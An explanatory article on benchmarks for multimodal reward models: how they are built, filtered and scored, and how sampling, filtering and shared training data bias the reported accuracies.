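# Benchmarks for multimodal reward models: what they measure and how shared training data biases them

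## What is a benchmark for multimodal reward models, and what does its score mean?

A multimodal reward model judges answers to prompts containing images or video. Given a photograph, a question about it and an answer, it returns a number rating the answer's quality. Some versions instead receive two answers and pick the better one. Developers use these judgements to train vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, and to choose among their outputs. A benchmark for reward models is a fixed set of judging tasks for which annotators have decided which answer is better. In the simplest case, a model's score is the percentage of tasks on which it agrees with the annotators.

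Reward models exist because human judgement is slow. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which introduced a dataset of ranked answers to image and video prompts, reports that annotators needed more than eight minutes per question on average in one category. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons, train a reward model on them, and use it to judge the rest. The model whose answers it judges is called the policy.

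Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, used one reward model in three ways. For training, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model, while keeping the policy close to its starting point. For Best-of-N selection, the policy generated N answers to the same prompt and they kept the highest-scoring one. For data filtering, they scored existing training examples and found that low-scoring ones often had problems, such as answers describing things absent from the image or questions paired with the wrong video.

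### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Both training data and benchmarks consist mostly of preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and one labelled rejected (worse). *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a caption that describes two brown horses beside a red fence, and a copy that changes the fence to blue. If the photograph shows a red fence, the original caption is the chosen answer.

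To learn from such pairs, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from it. Write $r_c$ for the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ for the score of the rejected one. The modelled probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is

$$P = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

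and the loss for the pair is $-\log P$. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss small.

If the red-fence caption scores 2.0 and the blue-fence caption 0.5, the difference is 1.5, so $P = \sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$ and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, $P$ falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give $P = 0.5$ and a loss of 0.69. The slope of the loss is about four and a half times steeper for the misordered pair than for the correctly ordered pair, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong.

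The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. Li, Fan and colleagues point out that the arbitrary constant added to both scores may differ between prompts, so a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning across prompts. This doesn't affect Best-of-N, which compares answers to the same prompt. But data filtering compares scores across prompts, and neither the loss nor a benchmark made of pairs tests whether those comparisons make sense.

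### Discriminative reward models and generative judges

A discriminative reward model outputs one number per answer. Zang and colleagues built theirs by replacing the last layer of a vision-language model, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that turns the model's internal state into a score. A generative judge instead writes its verdict in words, after developers prompt it with the question, the image and usually both answers. The prompt template that Lambert reproduces from text-only work instructs the judge to write a short explanation, then a letter for the better answer or for a tie, and to ignore the order and length of the answers.

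Some reward models produce both a written critique and a number. Wu (2025) calls these models semi-scalar in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*. The reward model in *MM-RLHF*, for example, writes a critique and then uses it to score the answer. Wu also separates pointwise scoring, in which the model rates each answer alone, from pairwise scoring, in which it compares two. A generative judge can do either.

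Neither generative judges nor discriminative reward models score higher on every benchmark. Lambert observes that generative judges tend to trail trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Li, Fan and colleagues found the opposite on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which covers answers in text and in images. The same 32-billion-parameter model scored 64.6% as a generative judge and 59.9% with a scoring layer. However, the discriminative version was unusually inexpensive to train, because its scoring layer learned from altered captions without any human preference labels. It was also faster, since it needed one pass per answer while the judge had to write out a verdict in both answer orders.

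### How benchmarks turn verdicts into a score

The basic metric is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. Li, Fan and colleagues count an exact tie as half a success. A correct pair counts the same whether the score margin is 0.01 or 5.

A discriminative model scores each answer separately, so the order of the two answers doesn't matter, but a pairwise judge may favour whichever comes first. To counter this, *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of judgements about single images, runs each judge five times per pair with the order shuffled and takes a majority vote. The score therefore depends partly on the number of runs. The macro average (defined below) of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 60.3% with one run to 62.7% with seven, while that of the open model Molmo-72B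 fell by 2.6 points between one run and five.

Another remedy is to present every pair in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer then scores 50% if the two results are averaged, and zero if both verdicts must be right. Without such a control, the score can be worthless. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, report that the original evaluation of a judge called R1-Reward always placed the correct answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored 100%. In their retest, R1-Reward scored 50.8% on VL-RewardBench.

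Benchmarks with several categories need a rule for combining them. Overall accuracy pools all pairs. The macro average takes the accuracy in each category and averages those figures with equal weight. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, as a judge on VL-RewardBench, whose released version has 1,247 pairs:

| Category | Pairs | GPT-5.2 accuracy | Weight in overall accuracy | Weight in macro average |
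|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 181 | 52.5% | 14.5% | 33.3% |
| Hallucination | 749 | 71.8% | 60.1% | 33.3% |
| Reasoning | 317 | 76.7% | 25.4% | 33.3% |

GPT-5.2's macro average is (52.5 + 71.8 + 76.7) / 3 = 67.0%. Those percentages correspond to about 95, 538 and 243 correct pairs, or 876 out of 1,247, so its overall accuracy is 70.2%. The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Zang and colleagues' reward model scores 84.7%, 62.5% and 62.9% on the same categories, which gives a macro average of 70.0% and an overall accuracy of 65.8%. It scores three points higher than GPT-5.2 on macro average but more than four points lower on overall accuracy.

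Li, Wei and colleagues recommend the macro average because hallucination pairs dominate their benchmark. But the macro average is noisier, because each general pair counts about four times as much as a hallucination pair and there are only 181 general pairs. The 95% margin of sampling error on general questions is roughly seven points either way, so GPT-5.2's score of 52.5% on them is compatible with guessing.

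The same arithmetic confirms a complaint by Zhang and colleagues that the published category scores of the model BaseReward do not match its published overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench. The category scores of 68.6%, 92.2% and 81.8% give an overall accuracy of 86.1%, but the reported figure is 82.2%.

*MM-RLHF* introduced a stricter metric for prompts with more than two answers. This metric, Acc+, is the share of prompts for which the model ranks every pair of answers correctly. A model that misranks one of a prompt's three pairs loses a third of the credit for that prompt under pairwise accuracy and all of it under Acc+. On the 170-pair benchmark that accompanies the dataset, Zhang and colleagues measured a pairwise accuracy of 68.24% and an Acc+ of 41.30% for GPT-5.2. Guessing also earns a lower score under Acc+, because random scores put three answers in the right order one time in six,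 and four answers one time in 24.

Best-of-4 accuracy measures how often a model picks the single good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) adopted it for *RewardBench 2*, a text-only benchmark, arguing that a lower chance score leaves more room between weak models and chance. A score of 60% is therefore 35 points above chance on best-of-4 but only 10 points above chance on pairwise accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

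### Agreement with whom, and on what?

All of these metrics measure agreement with particular annotators on particular pairs. Five graduate students checked the labels of VL-RewardBench. On a sample of 100 pairs, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 between individuals. If two people use both labels equally often, a kappa of 0.70 means that they give the same label 85% of the time. The students settled disagreements in the final labels by discussion, but some labels still rest on a convention. For instance, when both answers to a reasoning question were correct, they preferred the one with more complete and logical steps. A reward model that scored only the final answer would lose credit on such pairs even if it interpreted every image correctly.

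Malik and colleagues distinguish benchmarks that test correctness from those that test agreement with preferences, and they chose correctness because preferences are subjective. The distinction is useful, though many multimodal benchmarks test both. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), for example, contains 5,211 expert-annotated pairs in six domains, including general correctness and preference.

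The choice of pairs matters at least as much. Li, Wei and colleagues selected most of their pairs because small models misjudged them. Gemini models scored between 57% and 68% on the resulting benchmark, but above 95% on randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks. A model's accuracy at judging answers about images evidently depends on which answers it has to tell apart.

A score supports a broader claim about judgement only if it carries over to material with different prompts, answers from different models, and labels from different annotators than the training data. The uses described above require this. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain why it matters for training. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ sequences of 100 tokens, and any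 training set covers a tiny fraction of these. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy's answers further from those in the training set, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the source that supplied the training data. Developers typically split a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. The examples in the two parts differ, but they come from the same kinds of prompt, the same answer-writing models and the same labelling procedure. An out-of-distribution test changes at least one of these.

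A reward model can score very differently on two benchmarks. The benchmark in *MM-RLHF* is a random sample of the MM-RLHF dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on 50,000 pairs from that dataset, and it scored 94.7% on this benchmark but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. Some of that gap must come from difficulty, since VL-RewardBench was designed to be hard, but no one could have predicted the second score from the first.

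Li, Fan and colleagues give a clearer example because they varied only the training pairs. They trained scoring layers to rank a caption above an altered copy. When they changed every editable word in the copy instead of one, the task became much easier, and accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind rose from 82.0% to 99.6%. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench barely changed, going from 70.9% to 70.7%. Held-out accuracy can also understate accuracy on the benchmark. A scoring layer trained on RLAIF-V, a public dataset of AI-labelled pairs, reached 55.1% on held-out pairs from that dataset and 67.2% on the VL-RewardBench pairs that do not occur in it. This can happen when the training source is noisy or hard.

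A held-out split is still a legitimate test, but a narrower one. It estimates how often the model will agree with the same labelling procedure on further examples of the same kind. A developer needs that estimate if the reward model will only ever see such examples. *MM-RLHF*, for example, trained policies on its own preference pairs and used the reward model to weight them, giving more weight to pairs with a larger score gap. For that purpose, accuracy on MM-RLHF pairs is the relevant figure, and a score of 51.2% on another benchmark would not be a serious concern. But it is a mistake to present the in-distribution figure as evidence of the model's judgement in general.

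Whether a test is in-distribution depends on the reward model as well as the benchmark. VL-RewardBench took some of its pairs from RLAIF-V, so it is partly in-distribution for a reward model trained on RLAIF-V. It is out-of-distribution for the scoring layers trained on altered captions, whose training data shares no images with the benchmark. A leaderboard that lists both models in the same column does not show this difference.

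## How are benchmarks for judging answers about images built?

Benchmark builders must choose where the prompts and images come from, who writes the answers, who decides which answer is better, and which pairs to discard. The choice of which pairs to discard can change a model's score by thirty points.

Developers of reward models mostly test on three benchmarks: VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the last of which is the 170-pair sample of the MM-RLHF dataset. Zhang and colleagues call these the primary benchmarks, and *BaseReward* (2025) tests the reward model of the same name on all three. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth, MR²Bench-Image.

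### VL-RewardBench: 1,250 pairs from a pool of 100,000

Li, Wei and colleagues wanted pairs that cover realistic uses, trouble strong models and have an objectively better answer. They kept to one image and one question per prompt, and took their material from seven existing datasets:

| Dataset | Category | What it supplies | Amount considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | General | Preferences by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model | 681 pairs that people had verified |
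| WildVision | General | Preferences by users of an online demo | 6,484 pairs in English |
| POVID | Hallucination | Correct image descriptions and copies with injected errors | All pairs |
| RLAIF-V | Hallucination | AI labels of how faithful each answer is to the image | All pairs |
| RLHF-V | Hallucination | Preferences by human annotators | All pairs |
| MMMU-Pro | Reasoning | University-level questions with an answer key, no pairs | 1,568 questions |
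| MathVerse | Reasoning | Maths problems that depend on a figure, no pairs | 1,546 questions |

The first five datasets already contain answers and labels. Together they provide about 100,000 pairs, according to slides by Li, Wei and colleagues for a 2025 conference. To find the hard pairs, the researchers used four small vision-language models with about seven billion parameters each (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B). Each model judged every pair three times, with the two answers in random order, and the majority verdict counted as its judgement. The researchers kept a pair only if all four models preferred the rejected answer, which left 3,785 pairs, or 3.8% of the pool.

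A pair can pass this filter without being hard. Four judges guessing at random would all be wrong on one pair in 16, which would leave about 6,250 pairs. A pair can also pass because its source dataset marks the worse answer as chosen. Competent judges will then all disagree with the label, and the filter will keep the pair as difficult.

People therefore had to check every remaining pair. Three of the researchers went through them, spending about 65 seconds on each, and two more reviewed the pairs they kept. They discarded pairs whose chosen answer was the worse one, pairs with two wrong answers, and pairs that differed only in style. They also dropped blurred images and questions that needed more than graduate-level knowledge. Only 932 of the 3,785 pairs passed, about one in four. The checkers removed mislabeled pairs instead of reversing their labels, so each pair left in the benchmark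 has the label its source dataset gave it.

VL-RewardBench largely tests whether a judge notices when an answer invents an object. Of the 895 pairs tagged by type of mistake, 531 concern whether an object is in the picture; 184 concern recognition, such as reading text or identifying a scene; 69 concern attributes such as colour; and 60 concern counting.

The reasoning pairs took a different route. MMMU-Pro and MathVerse supply questions and correct answers but no worked solutions to compare, so Li, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them. They paired two solutions only if the word counts $l_1$ and $l_2$ satisfied

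$$\frac{|l_1 - l_2|}{\min(l_1, l_2)} < 0.1.$$

Two solutions could be paired only if they were similar in length, so a 100-word solution could be paired with one of 109 words but not one of 115. This stops a judge from scoring well by always preferring the longer text. The pairing produced 1,204 candidates. GPT-4o then drafted a label and a justification for each pair, and the researchers checked the drafts against the answer key. They dropped pairs in which both solutions were wrong and kept 318. The small models played no part in this selection.

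GPT-4o therefore wrote some of the reasoning solutions, drafted all the reasoning labels and was later tested as a judge. It scored 70.5% on these pairs, against 64.2% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Gemini led in both other categories. The checkers may have favoured GPT-4o's drafts, or GPT-4o may have been better at reasoning. With 318 pairs, the sampling error on a gap between two models is about seven points, so it's impossible to tell from these scores which explanation is right.

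The two routes give 932 + 318 = 1,250 pairs, of which the released version has 1,247. The chosen answer is longer than the rejected one about as often as it is shorter. The annotators agreed substantially (mean kappa 0.70, as above).

### What the filter does to the scores

Because the reasoning pairs skipped the sieve, VL-RewardBench contains its own comparison group. These are accuracies from the launch of the benchmark in November 2024:

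| Judge | Hallucination (filtered) | General (filtered) | Reasoning (unfiltered) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.1% | 31.6% | 51.1% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.1% | 32.2% | 57.1% | 29.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 41.1% | 35.6% | 59.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 32.8% | 38.1% | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 57.3% | 42.6% | 61.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 49.1% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
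| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5% | 50.8% | 64.2% | 67.2% |

Qwen2-VL-7B was used to filter the benchmark's pairs and was then evaluated on the benchmark. Its overall accuracy is 28.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and the shortfall comes entirely from the filtered categories. The LLaVA-OneVision model in the table, a different version of the one used for filtering, shows the same pattern. These scores are below chance because the benchmark consists mostly of pairs on which such models had already failed, so they don't show that the models judge worse than random guessing in general.

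Retesting Qwen2-VL-7B also helps to separate hard pairs from those it got wrong by chance. The model would have scored 0% on the filtered pairs if it had repeated all its earlier verdicts, and 50% if those verdicts had been random guesses. Under the crude assumption that the model either always errs on a pair or guesses at random, its score of 19.1% means that it guesses on 38% of the hallucination pairs and always errs on the other 62%. By the same calculation, it guesses on 63% of the general pairs. The filter therefore selected mostly consistent errors on hallucination pairs, but many chance errors on general ones.

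The filter also means that a higher score does not necessarily indicate better judgment. If all of Qwen2-VL-7B's misses were votes for the wrong answer rather than unreadable replies, a judge that reversed its every verdict would have an overall accuracy of 71.7%, higher than any model tested at launch, but would score 48.9% on the unfiltered reasoning pairs. A judge can score above chance on filtered pairs by not sharing the small models' tendencies, as well as by looking carefully at the image.

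Comparisons between models are also less reliable. InternVL2-8B beats Qwen2-VL-7B by 22 points on the hallucination pairs but by only eight on the reasoning pairs. At least part of the larger gap is probably because one of the two models was used to select the questions. A developer who chooses a judge by overall score would overestimate the difference between them.

Li, Wei and colleagues defend the method by hypothesizing that if several small models all fail on a pair, the cause is likely to be a basic limitation of such models rather than a quirk of one. Their results partly support this. Of the 16 models they tested, 11 scored below 50% on the hallucination pairs, including three 72-billion-parameter models that had no part in the filtering. But newer models of similar size do much better. In Yang and colleagues' tests of April 2026, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached a macro average of 66.7%, compared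 with 33.9% for its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B. Molmo-7B had 39.7% at launch, and the later Molmo2-8B reached 68.4%. Differences in set-up may account for some of the rise. Even so, the filtering seems to have selected pairs that exposed weaknesses common to models of 2024, and a benchmark built this way becomes easier as those models go out of use.

The launch results do not support Li, Wei and colleagues' conclusion that judges fail mainly at basic perception rather than at reasoning. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, erred on 80.9% of recognition pairs, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. However, the perception pairs were selected because small models misjudged them, and the reasoning pairs were not, so the same contrast would appear even if both kinds of judgement had been equally hard to begin with. A fair comparison needs unfiltered pairs of both kinds, or the same filter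 for both.

The filter helps separate strong models, which otherwise bunch together near the top, as the Gemini models did on random pairs. But the 932 filtered pairs make up less than 1% of the original pool, so a model's accuracy on them is a poor estimate of how often it will err on ordinary answers.

### Multimodal RewardBench: pairs from questions with known answers

Yasunaga and colleagues, at Meta, got difficulty in another way. They began with existing tests of vision-language models, had current models answer the questions, and looked for prompts that produced both a good and a bad answer. The 5,211 pairs fall into these domains:

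| Domain | Pairs | Source of prompts | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | VisitBench instructions, Nocaps images | Hired experts |
| General preference | 654 | VisitBench instructions, Nocaps images | Hired experts |
| Knowledge | 630 | MMMU-Pro | Answer key, then experts |
| Reasoning: maths | 514 | MathVista | Answer key, then experts |
| Reasoning: code | 582 | EMMA-Coding, Image2Struct | Source datasets, automatic check |
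| Safety | 1,008 | PAIRS, Hateful Memes | Source datasets |
| Short visual questions | 1,200 | RealworldQA, SEED-Bench, MMBench | Source datasets |

To build the knowledge and maths pairs, Yasunaga and colleagues had one of six models write ten solutions to each question. The six were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B, Molmo-7B and Aria. They then paired a solution that ended in the right answer with one that ended in a wrong answer. Because the same model wrote both, a judge cannot tell them apart by recognising a better model's style. They dropped the questions for which all ten solutions were right or all ten were wrong, about 20% of the total.

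A right final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, so three experts in the subject then read each of the chosen solutions and rejected about 40% of them. Roughly half of the questions survived both steps (0.8 × 0.6 = 48%). The experts did not need to examine the other solution in each pair, since its final answer was already wrong. A capable reward model can therefore solve the question itself and compare final answers without reading either argument, so its score on these pairs depends heavily on whether it could have answered the question.

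For the general domains, two randomly selected models answered each prompt. Three annotators decided whether each answer was correct and which was better. Pairs with only one correct answer went into the correctness domain, while pairs with two correct or two incorrect answers went into the preference domain. The benchmark excluded pairs if the annotators gave three different verdicts or a majority called a tie.

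In pilot rounds, all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Yasunaga and colleagues then told them to count only major errors and omissions, and to ignore disputes such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Unanimous agreement rose to 75%. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so pairs of annotators agreed about 83% of the time on average. That is close to the 85% implied by VL-RewardBench's kappa, although the two groups were judging different things.

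Yasunaga and colleagues describe the whole benchmark as expert-annotated, but experts labelled only the general, knowledge and maths pairs, which make up 2,421 pairs, or 46% of the total. The other labels come from the source datasets or from rules, and some of the rules leave patterns. In the PAIRS data, which tests for social bias, the prompt shows a person and asks something like whether the person is rich or poor. The answer labelled as better is always "unclear", so a judge that had learned to prefer that word would get all 508 pairs right without looking at the images. At launch, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.5% on these pairs and Llama 3.2 11B only 20.9%. This gap may reflect how readily each model hedges as much as how sensitive it is to bias.

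Image2Struct has a similar weakness. Its task is to reproduce a picture of an equation or table in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The chosen answer is always the original code, and the rejected one is always a model's attempt whose compiled output scored below 0.7 for similarity to the picture. A trained reward model could learn to tell original code from generated code. The judges tested at launch evidently did not, since their accuracy on all the coding pairs ranged from 49% to 65%.

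These pairs were not filtered to keep the ones small judges get wrong, so weak models score near chance rather than below it. At launch, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 48.9% overall and Llama 3.2 11B scored 52.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for the highest score at 72.0%.

Those launch scores include 500 pairs from Hateful Memes that later users cannot test. The dataset's licence restricts copying, so Meta left them out of the released benchmark, which has 4,711 pairs. The missing pairs, which asked judges whether a meme was mean, were among the hardest, and the best judge scored 60.6% on them. Recalculated from the category scores, accuracy on the released pairs is 73.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 73.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later model tested on those pairs must therefore score more than a point above the published 72.0% to match either model.

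### MM-RLHF-RewardBench: a sample of a training dataset

*MM-RLHF* randomly samples its benchmark prompts from the preference dataset it introduces, so almost everything about the benchmark follows from how that dataset was made.

The benchmark's prompts were drawn from more than 10 million questions in public collections, including VLFeedback, plus videos and a set of safety prompts. To keep variety while reducing the number, the images were grouped into 100 clusters by visual similarity and sampled from every cluster, which left about 30,000 prompts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with 72 billion parameters answered the image and safety prompts, and three models answered the video prompts. Over two months, more than 50 annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked all the answers to each prompt.

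If all the answers to a prompt were equally poor, an annotator wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, an annotator deliberately added errors to a copy of one. This saves prompts that would otherwise yield no pair, but people, not models, wrote or altered some of the chosen and rejected answers.

The benchmark takes ten random examples from each of the dataset's five categories (multiple-choice, long-answer, short-answer, safety and video). Each example has several ranked answers, and any two answers with different ranks can form a pair, so four ranked answers give six pairs and three ranked answers give three pairs. The benchmark has 170 pairs in total.

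The 170 pairs come from fewer prompts than the procedure suggests. The Acc+ figures in *MM-RLHF* imply a total of 46. In four of the five categories, the figures are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten prompts each, and in safety they are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six. The dataset's own reward model ranked every pair correctly on 7 multiple-choice, 10 long-answer, 5 short-answer, 8 video and 1 safety prompt, or 31 out of 46, which matches its published overall Acc+ of 67%. Pairs from one prompt share an image and some of their answers, so a model that misreads the image may misjudge several pairs at once. For a model that scores 85%, the 95% margin of error would be about five points if all 170 pairs were independent, and about ten points if the model always got a prompt's pairs all right or all wrong. The actual margin is somewhere between, so a lead of three or four points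 on this benchmark is little evidence that one model is better.

One experiment gives a hint about label quality. When the researchers gave the *MM-RLHF* reward model the annotators' written reasons in place of its own critique, it ordered every multiple-choice, long-answer and short-answer pair correctly, but its accuracy on safety was only 69%. Six prompts are too few to tell whether the safety rankings don't follow well from the stated reasons or the model could not use those reasons.

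The sampling does not select for difficulty. At launch, MM-RLHF's own reward model led with 85%, ahead of GPT-4o with 74%. The benchmark is also in-distribution for any reward model trained on MM-RLHF. Developers who train on that dataset have to remove the benchmark's 46 prompts first, or they will test on training examples.

### MR²Bench-Image: eight ranked answers to users' questions

The prompts in the first three benchmarks come largely from research datasets. Yang and colleagues instead used dialogues from the AI2 Playground, a website where the public can try the Molmo models. They summarised the questions of users who had consented to data use, then selected 240 prompts with the images those users had uploaded. A third are visual questions, a third involve safety and a third need reasoning.

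Eight models answered each prompt, and people ranked the answers. The models ranged from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 down to Qwen-7B and LLaVA-7B, which date from 2023. The standard version of the test uses four of the eight answers, chosen at random, and measures best-of-4 accuracy.

When a reward model scores answers one at a time, the four answers are ranked by score. Generative judges usually compare two answers, so Yang and colleagues had them judge all six pairings and counted wins. GPT-5 did about as well when asked directly for the best of four (87.5%) as it did by counting wins (87.1%). But R1-Reward, a judge trained on pairs, fell from 58.8% by counting wins to 40.0% when asked directly. The choice of procedure thus matters most for judges that were never trained on four answers at once.

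The wide range of answering models probably makes many of these choices easy. A 2023 model with seven billion parameters will often give a plainly worse answer than GPT-5, and a judge can pick the better answer by recognising the fluent, thorough style of a strong model. To prevent this, Multimodal RewardBench used two solutions from the same model in each of its knowledge and maths pairs.

GPT-5's score may be inflated for a related reason. It scored 87.1%, 14 points above the next judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a far larger lead than it has on any of the other three benchmarks. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini also each wrote one of the eight answers, so when four are drawn at random, at least one of theirs is included 79% of the time. If annotators often ranked GPT-5's answer first and GPT-5 favours its own answers, this would raise its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged its own answers and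 gained no such lead, but that would be expected if annotators ranked its answers first less often. GPT-5 may simply be the best judge. Scoring only the prompts where neither GPT-5 model wrote any of the four answers, about 50 of the 240, would test this directly.

### Scores at launch and in 2026

Yang and colleagues compared judges on all four benchmarks in April 2026. Their own reward model, built on the four-billion-parameter Molmo2-4B, came first on VL-RewardBench with 82.2% and on MM-RLHF-RewardBench with 92.4%. The best general-purpose models, prompted as judges, scored 75.0% and 81.8%. The reward model's training data included several of the datasets that those two benchmarks draw from.

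These figures are only roughly comparable with the launch scores, because prompts, numbers of runs and the handling of unclear replies all differ. Such differences can change a score greatly. On the same 170 pairs, *MM-RLHF* reports that LLaVA-Critic, a seven-billion-parameter judge, got 45% when it scored answers one at a time and 35% when it compared them, while Yang and colleagues measured 77.6%. They also measured 64.6% for GPT-5 on Multimodal RewardBench. The older GPT-4o's launch results work out at 72.8% on the released pairs, but GPT-5 is unlikely to be the worse judge.

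The 2026 comparison copies some figures, such as R1-Reward's 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, from earlier papers, so any flaw in the original tests carries over. The leading general-purpose judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so newer models may well score higher.

The table lists the four choices for each benchmark, along with the best scores at launch and in Yang and colleagues' comparison. VL-RewardBench scores are macro averages, and MR²Bench-Image scores are best-of-4 accuracies.

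| | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | MR²Bench-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,250 pairs (1,247 released) | 5,211 pairs (4,711 released) | 170 pairs from 46 prompts | 240 prompts, 4 answers each |
| Prompts and images | Five preference datasets, two reasoning tests | Existing tests of vision-language models | Random sample of the MM-RLHF dataset, including video | Summaries of real users' questions |
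| Who writes the answers | Source datasets; three commercial models for reasoning | Six models; answer keys and source datasets for the rest | Large models, with some answers written or altered by annotators | Eight models of very different strength |
| Who labels them | Source datasets or GPT-4o, then five researchers | Experts for 2,421 pairs, source datasets or rules for the rest | More than 50 annotators | Human annotators, who rank all eight |
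| What is filtered out | Pairs that any of four small models judged correctly (not for reasoning); bad or unclear labels | Questions always or never solved; flawed solutions; disputed pairs | No filter for difficulty | Four of the eight answers, at random |
| Best score at launch | 62.5% (Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024) | 72.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2025) | 85% (MM-RLHF-Reward, 2025) | 87.1% (GPT-5, 2026) |
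| Best score, April 2026 | 82.2% (Molmo2-4B reward model) | 82.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 92.4% (Molmo2-4B reward model) | 87.1% (GPT-5) |
| Best general-purpose judge, April 2026 | 75.0% (GPT-5) | 82.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.8% (InternVL3-78B) | 87.1% (GPT-5) |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

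## How are benchmarks for video and generated images built?

In the benchmarks described so far, the judge mostly compares written answers to a question about a still image. The task is different when the answer is a generated or edited image, or when the prompt contains a video.

Unlike maths problems, generated images have no known correct answer to check against, so benchmark builders need people to compare the candidates. These people must also weigh conflicting qualities. For example, one image may follow the instructions more closely while the other has fewer distorted hands.

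Video judges usually see a sample of frames instead of the whole recording, and the number of frames affects the score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the number of frames from 1 to 64 in *VideoRewardBench*. The accuracy of LLaVA-Critic-72B, a large judge trained only on images, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, while the reward model from *MM-RLHF* became slightly less accurate.

Some developers of video reward models have relied on held-out data to test them. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) trained a model on 16,000 pairs from ShareGPTVideo, a collection of video captions and preferences, and tested how well it judged answers about video on another 1,000. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested its model on 3,000 pairs from the same collection. The benchmarks below are meant to provide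 a broader test.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2: images as answers

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, assembled 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. The table gives the accuracy of three judges in their tests of late 2025:

| Task | What the judge compares | Source tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | Two images made from a description | 5 | 74.4% | 70.5% | 64.1% |
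| Image editing | Two edits of one to three input images | 6 | 74.9% | 73.8% | 67.3% |
| Interleaved generation | Two sequences of text and images, such as illustrated guides | 4 | 76.4% | 74.4% | 70.5% |
| Reasoning with images | Two solutions to a visual problem, some with sketches or crops | 6 | 79.5% | 70.2% | 56.6% |

Hu and colleagues had 23 models and agents answer prompts from 21 source tasks. They needed agents, which are language models that can run code and call image tools, because even Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a strong image model, often returned the wrong number of pictures. They took prompts from existing benchmarks, using only the test portions, and added two editing tasks of their own. One requires 10 to 50 words of text in the picture, and the other involves combining two or three images.

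To find informative pairs for the three generation tasks, Hu and colleagues had nine judges compare each pair in both orders, which gave 18 verdicts per pair. They discarded a pair if at least 90% of its verdicts agreed (at least 17 of the 18). VL-RewardBench kept the pairs that small models misjudged, but Hu and colleagues filtered before anyone had labelled the pairs, so they dropped those on which the judges agreed, rightly or wrongly. Weak judges therefore score near chance on their benchmark instead of far below it. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both used in the filtering, average 50.7% and 50.9%.

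All nine filter judges also appear in the results, which might put them at a disadvantage against models that were not judges, but the filter is unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not a judge, leads by only one to four points on the filtered tasks and by nine on reasoning, where the team did not use this filter.

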